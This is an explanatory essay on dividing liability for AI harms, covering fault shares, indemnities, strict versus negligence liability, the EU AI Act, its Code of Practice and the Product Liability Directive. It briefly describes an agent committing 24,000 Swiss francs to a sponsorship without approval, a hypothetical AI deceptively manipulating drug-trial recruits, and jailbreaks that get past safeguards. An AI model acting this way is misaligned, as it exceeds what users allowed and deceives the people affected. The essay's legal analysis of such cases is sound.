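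Comparative fault gives a jury no method for setting the percentages. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, lists four factors: how far each company's contribution caused the harm, how far its decisions contributed to the defect, what it could know about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. These factors can support different divisions of fault. In the clinic case, the provider knew the most about the model, but the clinic was closest to the patient.

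*Acting with AI*, published in June 2026, proposes that courts work from the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the system's answers and actions, and any approvals. When an agent takes a harmful step, the court would ask whether the user had set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller goals connected that goal to the step, whether the agent's permissions covered the step, and whether the step was risky enough to need confirmation but went ahead without it.

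In one of the paper's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but he had never approved a payment of that size. Under the paper's approach, the developer, tool provider or deployer could therefore be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. The man's own share of the liability would rise if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts. If an agent instead abandoned the user's goal altogether, the developer would be strictly liable under this approach.

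The clinic case also resembles the paper's category of a person following the system's advice, which the paper compares to a professional relying on a consultant. Most of the fault lies with the professional if they ignore uncertainty the system shows, but more of it shifts to whoever designed the system if it hides its uncertainty. The clinic never saw the warning, which shifts some of the fault from the clinic to the firm. But a clinic should know to check doses even without a reminder.

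A log is a good way to find out what happened, but much of how to divide the cost remains a matter of judgment. It may show that the warning was missing without showing why the firm removed it or how the provider had tested the model. The company that keeps the log may also be a defendant, so *Acting with AI* would let courts hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled them. The model bill requires developers to keep safety records for six years. Nobody has yet compared the paper's scheme with how courts decide such cases.

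### When the software firm cannot pay

Suppose the jury finds the provider 20% at fault, the firm 50% and the clinic 30%, and the patient not at fault. If all three could pay, they would pay $200,000, $500,000 and $300,000 respectively. But the firm is insolvent and uninsured.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The patient recovers $200,000 from the provider and $300,000 from the clinic, and bears the other $500,000.

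Under joint and several liability, the patient may recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies. The patient might collect $1,000,000 from the provider, which could then bring a contribution claim to make the other defendants pay their shares. If the firm is insolvent and the other two companies split its $500,000 share in proportion to their fault, 20 to 30, the provider pays another $200,000 and the clinic another $300,000, for totals of $400,000 and $600,000.

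Since the 1980s most American states have limited or abolished joint and several liability. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the patient's loss is economic and $400,000 is for pain and suffering, the provider pays $320,000, the clinic pays $480,000 and the remaining $200,000 goes uncompensated.

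Several liability would appeal to the provider, which did not run the firm and may never have heard of the clinic. Joint and several liability can be very harsh on a defendant with a small share of the fault. If the provider were 1% at fault and nobody else could pay, it would owe the full $1,000,000, and lawyers would have good reason to look for a small fault in the richest company available. Some states therefore apply joint and several liability only to defendants above a certain share of fault, often half. Neither the provider nor the clinic would reach that threshold in this case.

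But somebody has to bear the firm's share, and the patient is the only one of the four who did nothing wrong. The provider accepted the firm as a customer, and the clinic chose its product. Either could have asked whether the firm was insured, which the patient had no practical way to do. This seems to justify joint and several liability for companies with a substantial share of the fault, though much less clearly for a provider with only 1% of it.

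The same rules matter even more in cases of crime, because fraudsters have usually disappeared or spent the money. Under the Third Restatement, a defendant that failed to guard against a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing is responsible for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Otherwise a jury could assign 95% of the fault to the criminal, and a company whose job was to prevent the crime would pay very little. A model provider can therefore owe a very large sum if a court decides it should have guarded against a crime.

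### Moving the cost by contract

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If the firm had promised to indemnify the provider and could pay, it would bear the provider's $200,000 as well as its own $500,000. But the firm is insolvent, so even with that promise the provider would still pay $400,000 under joint and several liability. If the clinic had made the promise instead, it would pay the whole $1,000,000 and the provider would pay nothing.

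If the provider had instead agreed to indemnify the clinic for up to $250,000 of its losses, the provider would pay $650,000 and the clinic $350,000. A term requiring the firm to carry $500,000 of liability insurance might have been more useful. If the policy covered the accident, the patient would recover everything, and neither the provider nor the clinic would pay more than its own share.

| The $1,000,000 loss in the clinic case | Patient recovers | Provider pays | Firm or its insurer pays | Clinic pays |
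|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Firm insolvent, several liability | $500,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Firm insolvent, joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| The same, with California's limit | $800,000 | $320,000 | $0 | $480,000 |
| Joint and several, clinic indemnifies provider | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
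| Joint and several, provider covers $250,000 for clinic | $1,000,000 | $650,000 | $0 | $350,000 |
| Firm insolvent but insured for $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |

According to the Future of Life Institute, leading developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to downstream companies that have little ability to test the model or make it safe. Its bill would void any promise to indemnify the developer for liability under the bill. The developer could still bring contribution claims, so the firm would remain responsible for its own 50%. This seems a reasonable compromise when a small customer has to accept the developer's terms, but less so when a large hospital group negotiates a lower price in exchange for accepting more risk. The developer could still indemnify its customers.

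Ball (2025), in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, would rely much more on contracts to divide liability. AI systems acting for each side would negotiate terms for commercial agents, using estimates of how risky each use is. A florist might get a generous indemnity from the AI company and a hospital a much smaller one. The contracts could also provide compensation for outsiders, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. In exchange, AI companies would get protection from tort claims. Ball thinks this would be more predictable than lawsuits, in which a few lucky plaintiffs win large sums, but does not offer it as a solution for catastrophes.

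The plan makes good sense between companies, because the provider, the firm and the clinic could agree in advance who must check doses and who pays if nobody does. But the patient may not have signed anything, and the scam victims certainly didn't. A reader replying to Ball makes this point and adds that the terms anyone will accept depend on who would bear the loss without a contract. A provider that outsiders can sue has to offer them something to settle their claims in advance, while a provider already shielded from those claims only has to offer the legal minimum.

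### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should try to reduce the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the next accident if prevention costs less than the accident would.

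Haykel thinks that developers will often be the cheapest cost avoiders for harms by AI agents, because they control the design, training data and safety measures, while users usually lack the expertise to do much. This is plausible when someone uses an agent at home. In the clinic case, however, the firm could have prevented the accident at almost no cost by leaving the warning alone, and the clinic could have checked the dose in a few minutes. Making the model better at doses would probably have cost far more than either precaution, but it would also have helped the patients of every other company that uses the model.

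The answer therefore depends on the precaution. Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's AI project, makes a similar point in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*. An AI product consists of layers, with the general-purpose model at the bottom, and each company can take only the precautions that its layer allows. Only the model's provider can choose the original training data. If another company runs the finished product, that company is usually the one that can monitor its use. Geistfeld would give each company duties that match what it can control.

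Picking a single cheapest avoider works best when two precautions would prevent the same accidents, because paying for both would waste money. If better training and checks by the clinic prevent different accidents, both may be worth having, and both companies then need a reason to act.

### Why a fixed share can be too weak

Suppose wrong doses from one assistant cause $100,000 of harm in an average year. The provider could prevent $40,000 of it by spending $30,000 on better testing, and the clinic could prevent a different $40,000 by spending $30,000 on checks. Both precautions are worthwhile. Together they cost $60,000 and leave $20,000 of harm, for a total of $80,000 instead of $100,000.

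Now suppose a strict liability rule makes the provider and the clinic each pay half of all the harm, whatever they did. If the provider spends $30,000 on testing, its share of the damages falls by only $20,000, because the clinic gets the other half of the benefit. The clinic faces the same calculation, so neither acts and the harm stays at $100,000.

Under negligence, a careless company pays for the harm that reasonable care would have prevented. The provider can spend $30,000 on testing or pay $40,000 in damages, so it tests. The clinic has the same choice and makes its checks. Negligence can therefore give each of them the full incentive to take care, although the harm occurs only once. In the notation of the Hand formula, a company with a fixed share, s, of strict liability takes a precaution only when:

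B < s × (P₀ − P₁) × L

A company that bears 20% of the losses will pay for a precaution only if the precaution saves more than five times what it costs. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz analysed this problem in general terms in 1989.

The argument is good against fixed shares, but it doesn't rule out every form of strict liability. The provider and the clinic would save $20,000 together if both agreed to take care, and large companies that deal with each other regularly might well do so. A court could also make the shares depend on what each party did, as the Future of Life Institute's bill would. Making the provider fully liable would give it a full incentive to test, but the clinic would have no incentive to take care unless the provider's contract created one.

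Negligence also works only if the court can recognise careless testing. If it can't, the provider may save its $30,000 and still win the case. When both companies have been careful, patients bear the remaining $20,000 of harm, which the companies would have to pay under strict liability.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares building the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. If someone runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, a court deciding a negligence claim asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or required such a large vehicle. Weil expects courts to judge negligence claims against AI companies just as narrowly, without questioning the decision to release a model, though Ramakrishnan disagrees.

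Weil also thinks that following best practice may not be enough, because nobody has solved the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. A company that must pay for harm even when it followed best practice has a reason to look for better methods, or to wait until they exist. It also knows far more about its systems than a regulator does. Weil argues that if the benefits of a new model exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to go ahead and pay for the harm.

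Strict liability still cannot make a company pay more than it has, so Weil also wants punitive damages for near misses. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover those injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the larger risk the incident reveals, which is that the company released a system that deceives people and might have done something much worse.

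How well this works depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If M is the largest sum a company and its insurers can pay for one incident, and n is the number of near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe costing up to n × M. If M is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but $100 billion with ten. Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests that governments may need to approve models in advance if near misses turn out to be rare.

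Courts would also have to change existing law a good deal. They generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, though it has sometimes considered harm that the conduct could have caused. Companies would also have a strong incentive to prevent near misses in particular. They might do this by making their models safer, but they might instead train away the small, visible failures and leave the dangerous tendency in place.

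### Replies to Weil

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) questions the assumption that developers know how to prevent the harm. Strict liability forces a company to use what it knows about reducing risk, but if it knows no affordable way to do so, the liability is only a penalty. Choi accepts that people who think AI is not ready for public release should still prefer strict liability, because they want the penalty. This is probably Choi's main disagreement with Weil, who thinks that a company that cannot make its system safe should consider waiting, and that liability for all the harm gives it a reason to wait.

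Choi prefers negligence because courts would examine what the people who built the system did. Under one version, courts would judge these builders as they judge doctors, by the customs of their profession, and would accept a minority approach with a recognised following. Builders could then experiment in a field where experts disagree, but they would still be liable for obviously bad practices. However, doctors owe duties to their patients, and AI industry customs deserve less trust when the people at risk are strangers to the builders. Choi also warns that companies might outsource work to avoid responsibility for it.

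Weil's claim about benefits is weaker than it looks. Suppose a model brings society $100 million of benefits and causes $30 million of harm, but its provider earns only $20 million. If the provider had to pay for all the harm, it would withhold the model, even though releasing it would leave society $70 million better off. It could raise its prices, but it can't charge people who benefit without being customers.

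This problem is worst for providers of open-weight models, which may earn nothing from most of their users. Weil thinks the developer of such a model could plausibly be liable even when someone has modified it somewhat. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer remains responsible for changes it should have known the release would make possible, which would usually include training away the safeguards. A large company might absorb that risk, but a university or small company might stop releasing models. However, a free product can injure other people as badly as an expensive one.

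Small companies also have less to lose before they go bankrupt, so strict liability would put the most pressure on the companies best able to pay, which may not be the ones taking the greatest risks. Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers have their own reasons to ask how a model behaves before covering it. But they would need much better ways of estimating the harm a model might do, and high premiums could drive small developers out of the market.

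In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, summarised on the American Law Institute's website, Geistfeld argues that supporters of strict liability have overlooked another cost. He says they assume that companies' insurance would compensate victims efficiently, but expanding liability would substantially raise the cost of compensating injuries through insurance.

Strict liability fits Weil's drug trial well, because nobody told the system to manipulate people. It is a poor fit when the harm comes mainly from the user's choices. In the scam case, the provider would pay for a crime that someone else planned, using a letter any good writer could have produced. Weil seems willing to accept this, and counts large scams among the harms that negligence law misses. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It might impose strict liability when a system does serious harm that no user asked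 for, and leave misuse to negligence.

### Safe harbours and compensation funds

Rane would offer safe harbours to companies that report dangerous behaviour, but a legislature could set other conditions, such as passing an outside audit or publishing information about the model. Ball describes two versions as plausible compromises. In one, a central regulator sets the conditions. In the other, companies earn protection by following the industry's best practices, but they can depart from those practices and rely on insurance instead.

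Protecting one party from liability shifts the cost to others. If the provider in the clinic case had complete immunity and the firm were still insolvent, the patient would recover only $300,000 under several liability. If the law let the patient collect everyone's share from the clinic, the clinic would pay the full $1,000,000 despite being only 30% at fault. This is a strong reason for caution about bills that protect developers but leave doctors or other professionals responsible for errors. A doctor may be able to catch an absurd dose but cannot control how the provider trained the model.

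Haykel doubts that the science of AI safety is mature enough to justify full immunity. Private auditors who depend on developers' fees may compete by being lenient, an audit may be out of date within months, and the riskiest developers may not volunteer. More limited protection could cap damages, or apply only to claims by customers who had agreed to the terms, leaving injured outsiders free to sue. The second option looks better, because customers can at least read the terms and decide whether to buy.

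Compensation funds are designed around the victim's needs. The industry-funded National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s without requiring claimants to prove fault. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay victims when the responsible company cannot or will not, and then try to recover the money from that company. A fund of the second kind would suit the clinic case because it could pay the patient $1,000,000 promptly and seek repayment from the provider and the clinic afterwards. The industry as a whole would bear the insolvent firm's share.

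AI can cause so many kinds of harm that nobody has the data to set contributions to a fund properly, whereas oil spills and vaccine injuries are fairly well understood. If joining is voluntary, the safest companies may stay out. If the fund pays for everything and never recovers money from careless companies, its members have less reason to take care. A fund also can't help people who never learn that AI was involved. A fund would work better if it began with a narrow category of harm, and Haykel suggests unauthorised transactions by financial agents. Insurers have already begun selling AI liability cover to small businesses, and *Acting with AI* suggests that they could charge less for systems with good logs and confirmation steps.

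### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute may eventually give American courts more guidance. In October 2024, its Council approved the start of *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Judges will not have to follow the result, but they often rely on the Institute's work. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are writing drafts for a group of advisers that includes judges, scholars, lawyers for injured people, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Each finished part then needs the Council's approval and a vote of the members.

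The project is still at an early stage. The American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) describes a second preliminary draft, which the advisers discussed on 26 June. The draft had five sections that base the project on AI models and systems, and three on whether AI is a product or a service. It did not yet cover what would make an AI product defective. The Institute scheduled another meeting for 30 October.

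Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that the project is starting with companies that supply AI and will cover users later. Under one planned principle, anyone who distributes, provides or releases an AI model or system must take reasonable care. Geistfeld also expects the project to need strict liability for some cases where nobody can reconstruct why a system failed, which would put it somewhere between Choi's position and Weil's. The project could easily take a decade, though courts may cite the drafts sooner. Even then, it may not help the victims in the scam case, because it currently covers only bodily injury and property damage.

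## How EU law divides duties along the chain

The European Union deals with harm from AI mainly through two laws. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets out what companies must do in advance, and public authorities enforce it with fines. The new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) governs who compensates people injured by defective products, including software. A provider that complies with the AI Act can still have to pay compensation under the Directive.

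### Models and systems

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, the finished products. Article 3 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) distinguishes the model's provider from the deployer of a finished system. It calls a company that builds a system on the model a "downstream provider", which has its own duties.

Many real companies fit these roles less neatly than the three in the clinic case. CERRE observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act suggest. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, treats companies that fine-tune models as a separate group, for which the Act has no role.

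The split between models and systems also affects what each company has to foresee. Article 3 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using an AI system in a way that departs from its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition does not mention models. Companies that sell high-risk systems must plan for such misuse, so if the assistant counts as high-risk, the software firm would have to plan for misuse such as a clinic no longer checking answers.

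For models, foreseeability is part of the definition of systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale along the chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

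Neither invented case fits this definition well, because weaker models can also write a persuasive letter and get doses wrong, probably more often. The Act therefore requires the model's provider to do little about either harm beyond informing other companies.

### What a provider owes the companies downstream

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must give companies that intend to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties, though it may protect trade secrets. If the provider's tests showed that the model often gets doses wrong, the software firm could hardly understand the model's limitations without being told.

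A provider that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The exception spares small developers some paperwork, and anyone can examine an open model. But examining the weights doesn't show how often a model gets doses wrong, so a small medical firm would have to test for that itself.

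Article 53 covers only information, so the model's provider need not check whether the firm reads the documents, keeps the warning or passes anything on to the clinic. Article 25 goes further for high-risk systems. As amended in July by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it expressly requires a company that supplies a model for such a system to sign a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help the system's provider needs to comply. Suppliers of most open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. It is unclear how the publisher of an open-weight model is supposed to sign an agreement with a company it has never heard of.

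### When someone else becomes the provider

Article 25 also moves responsibility from one company to another. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the clinic had set up an ordinary chatbot to advise its patients on medicines instead of buying an assistant, and the resulting system were high-risk, the clinic would become its provider and take on a provider's duties.

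The chatbot's original provider would then no longer count as the provider of that system. Under the amended article, it would still have to give the clinic technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

This is fair to a provider that keeps medical customers out. It is less fair if the provider forbids medical use in its terms while its sales staff try to sell to hospitals. Article 25 doesn't expressly require the provider to enforce the restriction, so the clinic could end up with all the duties and no help from the provider.

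A different test applies to someone who modifies a model. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use computing as an indicator. The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

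For example, if the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a modifier would have to use more than 10²⁶ to become a provider. A university that fine-tuned the model with 10²¹ operations would use one hundred-thousandth of that threshold. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes.

The threshold protects thousands of small companies from duties they could not carry out, but the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger. Training the safeguards out of an open-weight model takes very little computing, so a person who does this will almost never become the model's provider under the guidelines, and the original provider remains the only company with duties for the model.

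### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duty to mitigate covers risks from the "use" of a model, so a provider can't ignore a risk just because the harm would depend on someone else's actions.

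The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to comply with Article 55, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still satisfy Article 55 by other adequate means.

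A model's danger depends partly on products that its provider did not build. The chapter covers models, not systems, but under its principle of context, assessments should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software into which others may integrate the model and the computing available when it runs. These can change how well safeguards work. A model that cannot break into a network through a chat window may be able to do so once another company connects it to hacking tools and lets it run for a week.

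Several of the chapter's measures then put this principle into practice:

- Before release, the provider tests the model in the settings where it expects people to use it, with similar tools. These include products planned for the model, and known uses of similar models if the provider can't rule out a similar use of its own.
- Its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, explains its assumptions about how others will use and integrate the model.
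- After release, it monitors the model and updates the report if the model's uses or integrations change materially.
- It keeps a description of how products integrate the model, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

The last condition is much easier to meet than the American negligence standard, which covers what a company should have known. A provider that never asks its customers what they are building will have little to describe. But that provider would find the monitoring and testing requirements harder to meet, since known uses of other companies' models count too. For open-weight models, the chapter suggests watching public forums and software repositories, which would reveal popular products but not how a private clinic uses a model.

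### Proportionate to what?

Article 56 requires the code's measures to be proportionate to the risks, taking into account their severity and probability and the different ways they may arise along the chain. The chapter applies this mainly to the amount of scrutiny, particularly how much detail the provider must document and report. It also lets a provider reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

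Under the chapter, the provider decides in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, justifies that level and adds a safety margin for mistakes. If the risk is too high, the provider must reduce it before proceeding, and may have to limit access or withdraw the model. It must do so even if the safeguards are expensive, whereas the Hand formula compares a precaution's cost with the harm it avoids. The chapter gives some weight to legitimate users' interests by encouraging methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. Small companies may also report in less detail.

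Such a rule suits catastrophic risks better than a calculation based on probabilities nobody knows. Its weakness is that each provider writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a lenient standard, but it needs enough experts to recognise one. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* edition, the chairs who led the drafting said they had assumed only about five to 15 companies would fall under these duties, but still wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

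### Models similar to ones already judged safe

Under the chapter, a provider can do less work on a model that resembles one whose risks are already acceptable. For each systemic risk, the provider first needs a "safe reference model" that has gone through the full assessment or was on the market before the chapter was published. The provider must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

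The new model then qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" if the provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the model scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and no known difference would materially increase the risk. Small gains in ability don't disqualify it if they leave the risk materially unchanged.

A provider whose model qualifies can skip outside evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider also doesn't have to file the report otherwise required every six months on its most capable models. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

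This resembles the competitor clauses in company frameworks but is much stricter. A reference model's risks must be acceptable, so a careless rival's model does not qualify. A provider also rarely knows enough about a rival's closed model to use it as a reference. Companies therefore mostly compare their own models with each other, which is sensible when they release a smaller or cheaper version of a model they have already tested.

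Models already on the market in July 2025 are a weaker basis for comparison because they can qualify without having gone through the chapter's full assessment. Small increases could also add up if each new model became the reference for the next. The chapter does not expressly rule this out, but the required safety margin and the AI Office's scrutiny should make a long series of such increases hard to defend.

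The chapter treats added risk more simply in one place. A provider need not protect a model's weights against theft if anyone can download a more capable model, because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An earlier draft also included large-scale illegal discrimination. In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters moved it to a list of risks that providers could consider.

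The drafters' reason was that model providers do not know how their models are used further along the chain. If a bank uses a model to judge loan applications, whether applicants face discrimination depends on the bank's data, its instructions to the model and what its staff do with the scores. The bank can examine all of these, while the provider may not even know that the bank is a customer.

Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected. They pointed out that the legal definition of systemic risk expressly includes fundamental rights and argued that a voluntary code should not narrow a law the legislature had already agreed. They also argued that bias can enter a model in training and reach every product built on it. Each downstream company would then have to find and correct the same fault without access to the training data.

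The final text is a compromise. Risks to fundamental rights are one of five types that a provider must consider when it looks for systemic risks, with discrimination and privacy among the examples. But they are not among the four risks that a provider must always assess, and the provider can drop a risk if it finds that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

The drafters' reason is sound for discrimination that arises from a bank's own choices, but weak for bias in the model itself, which the provider can measure by giving the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It also fits poorly with the rest of the chapter, where providers are expected to foresee how others will use a model to build weapons or attack networks. A better argument is that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models, and older, much simpler systems discriminate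 too.

### What the authorities can enforce in December 2026

The July amendments delayed the rules on high-risk systems but left the duties of model providers in place. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the amendments did not roll back anything already in force.

| Rules | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Documentation, systemic risk and other duties for models | In force since August 2025. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply |
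| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 25 | From 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| New Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

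The maximum fine for breaches by model providers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The amendments also gave the AI Office direct powers over many AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a company runs on its own model. In the clinic case, the Commission would supervise the model's provider, and national authorities would supervise the software firm and the clinic. If the assistant is a medical device that needs outside approval, the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to it until August 2028, though medical device law already applies.

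The Act's new ban on sexual images most directly sets out what a company must do about other people's misuse. It covers systems intended to make such images. The seller of a general image generator also breaks the law if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and the seller must correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

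Under the recitals (introductory notes that guide interpretation) of the European Union's amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A company must expect users to try to get past its safeguards, at least by methods that don't require significant technical modification. It must therefore plan for jailbreaks, but probably not for someone who retrains the system to remove its refusals. Its duties after people get past its safeguards also depend on how it released the system.

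A user who makes such an image on purpose also breaks the law if the Act counts the user as a deployer, but that doesn't excuse the company that left out the safeguards. This seems a good approach to other serious misuse, because it combines foreseeability with a realistic standard of care. It would be harder to extend to fraud, because a forbidden letter is much harder to define than a forbidden image. The ban covers systems rather than models, so a company that publishes weights without an interface or other software may fall outside it.

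### The new Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if they took reasonable care. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, however a company supplies it. A model inside someone else's product is likely to count as a component, and the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the product.

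A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration. They must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A warning may count in the manufacturer's favour, but according to the Directive's recitals it cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

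Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The new Directive limits this defence when the product stays within the "manufacturer's control". That phrase covers changes that the manufacturer makes or authorises, and it also applies if the manufacturer is merely able to supply software updates. A manufacturer can therefore be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety. It is not liable merely because a customer refused to install an update that would have fixed the problem.

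A provider that runs a model on its own servers clearly keeps this kind of control. It is less clear whether an open-weight provider does, since it can publish a new version but can't make anyone use it. An unfortunate side effect of the rule is that a company that keeps the ability to correct its model also stays responsible longer for faults that arise later. But a company that gives up control is still liable for defects present at release.

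Liability under the Directive is joint and several, and a manufacturer owes no less when a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. It can try to recover some of the money from that person afterwards under national law. A victim whose own carelessness contributed to the damage may receive less. No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes to the injured person.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the original makers, is liable for the resulting defects. This protects volunteers and many university projects. A large company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services will find it harder to claim that it acted outside a commercial activity. Some open-weight licences also restrict use too much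 to count as free and open-source.

### The clinic case under the Directive

Suppose the clinic case happens in an EU country in 2027, and both the assistant and the model came onto the market after 9 December 2026. The patient's best claim is against the software firm, which sold an assistant that gave a dangerous dose without any warning.

To win against the model's provider, the patient must show that the model itself was defective and made the assistant defective. Much depends on how safe people may expect a general-purpose model to be. Nobody expects it to be right about everything, but a model that confidently states a dangerous dose of a common medicine may well be defective if the provider sells it to medical companies. A ban on medical use in the provider's terms would help the provider, but much less if the provider knew that customers ignored the ban.

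The provider has three possible defences. The first, available to component makers, is that the defect came from the design of the firm's product. Like the similar American argument, it works only if the firm's own changes caused the wrong dose.

Where national law allows it, the provider could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but a simple test would probably have found a wrong dose of a common medicine. Third, the provider could argue that a wrong dose is just bad information, which the new Directive still does not treat as a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

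That argument should probably fail. The horseradish advice was unrelated to the physical newspaper that carried it, whereas the assistant's purpose is to produce answers. If every wrong answer counted as mere information, the Directive would cover very little of what language models do. But no EU court has settled the point for AI-generated advice.

The Directive also helps the patient with evidence. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant documents. If a company refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient has shown that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

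If the patient wins against the provider and the firm is insolvent, the provider owes the full $1,000,000, with no reduction for the clinic's failure to check. An American patient could count on this only in some states. The clinic did not make the product, so a claim against it would depend on national law, which usually requires fault.

The scam victims would get nothing under the Directive, which covers injury, property damage and loss of data but not money sent to fraudsters. They would also have to rely on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

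### "Users can check"

In a ruling reported in June 2026, a Munich regional court rejected a defence that AI companies often use. Google's AI summaries, which appear above ordinary search results, had falsely linked two local publishing companies to scams. The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

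Google argued that users could follow the links and check the answers, and already knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*, the court replied that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check everything. It treated each summary as Google's own statement and found no indication in it that it might be unreliable. DW's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reports that the court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal.

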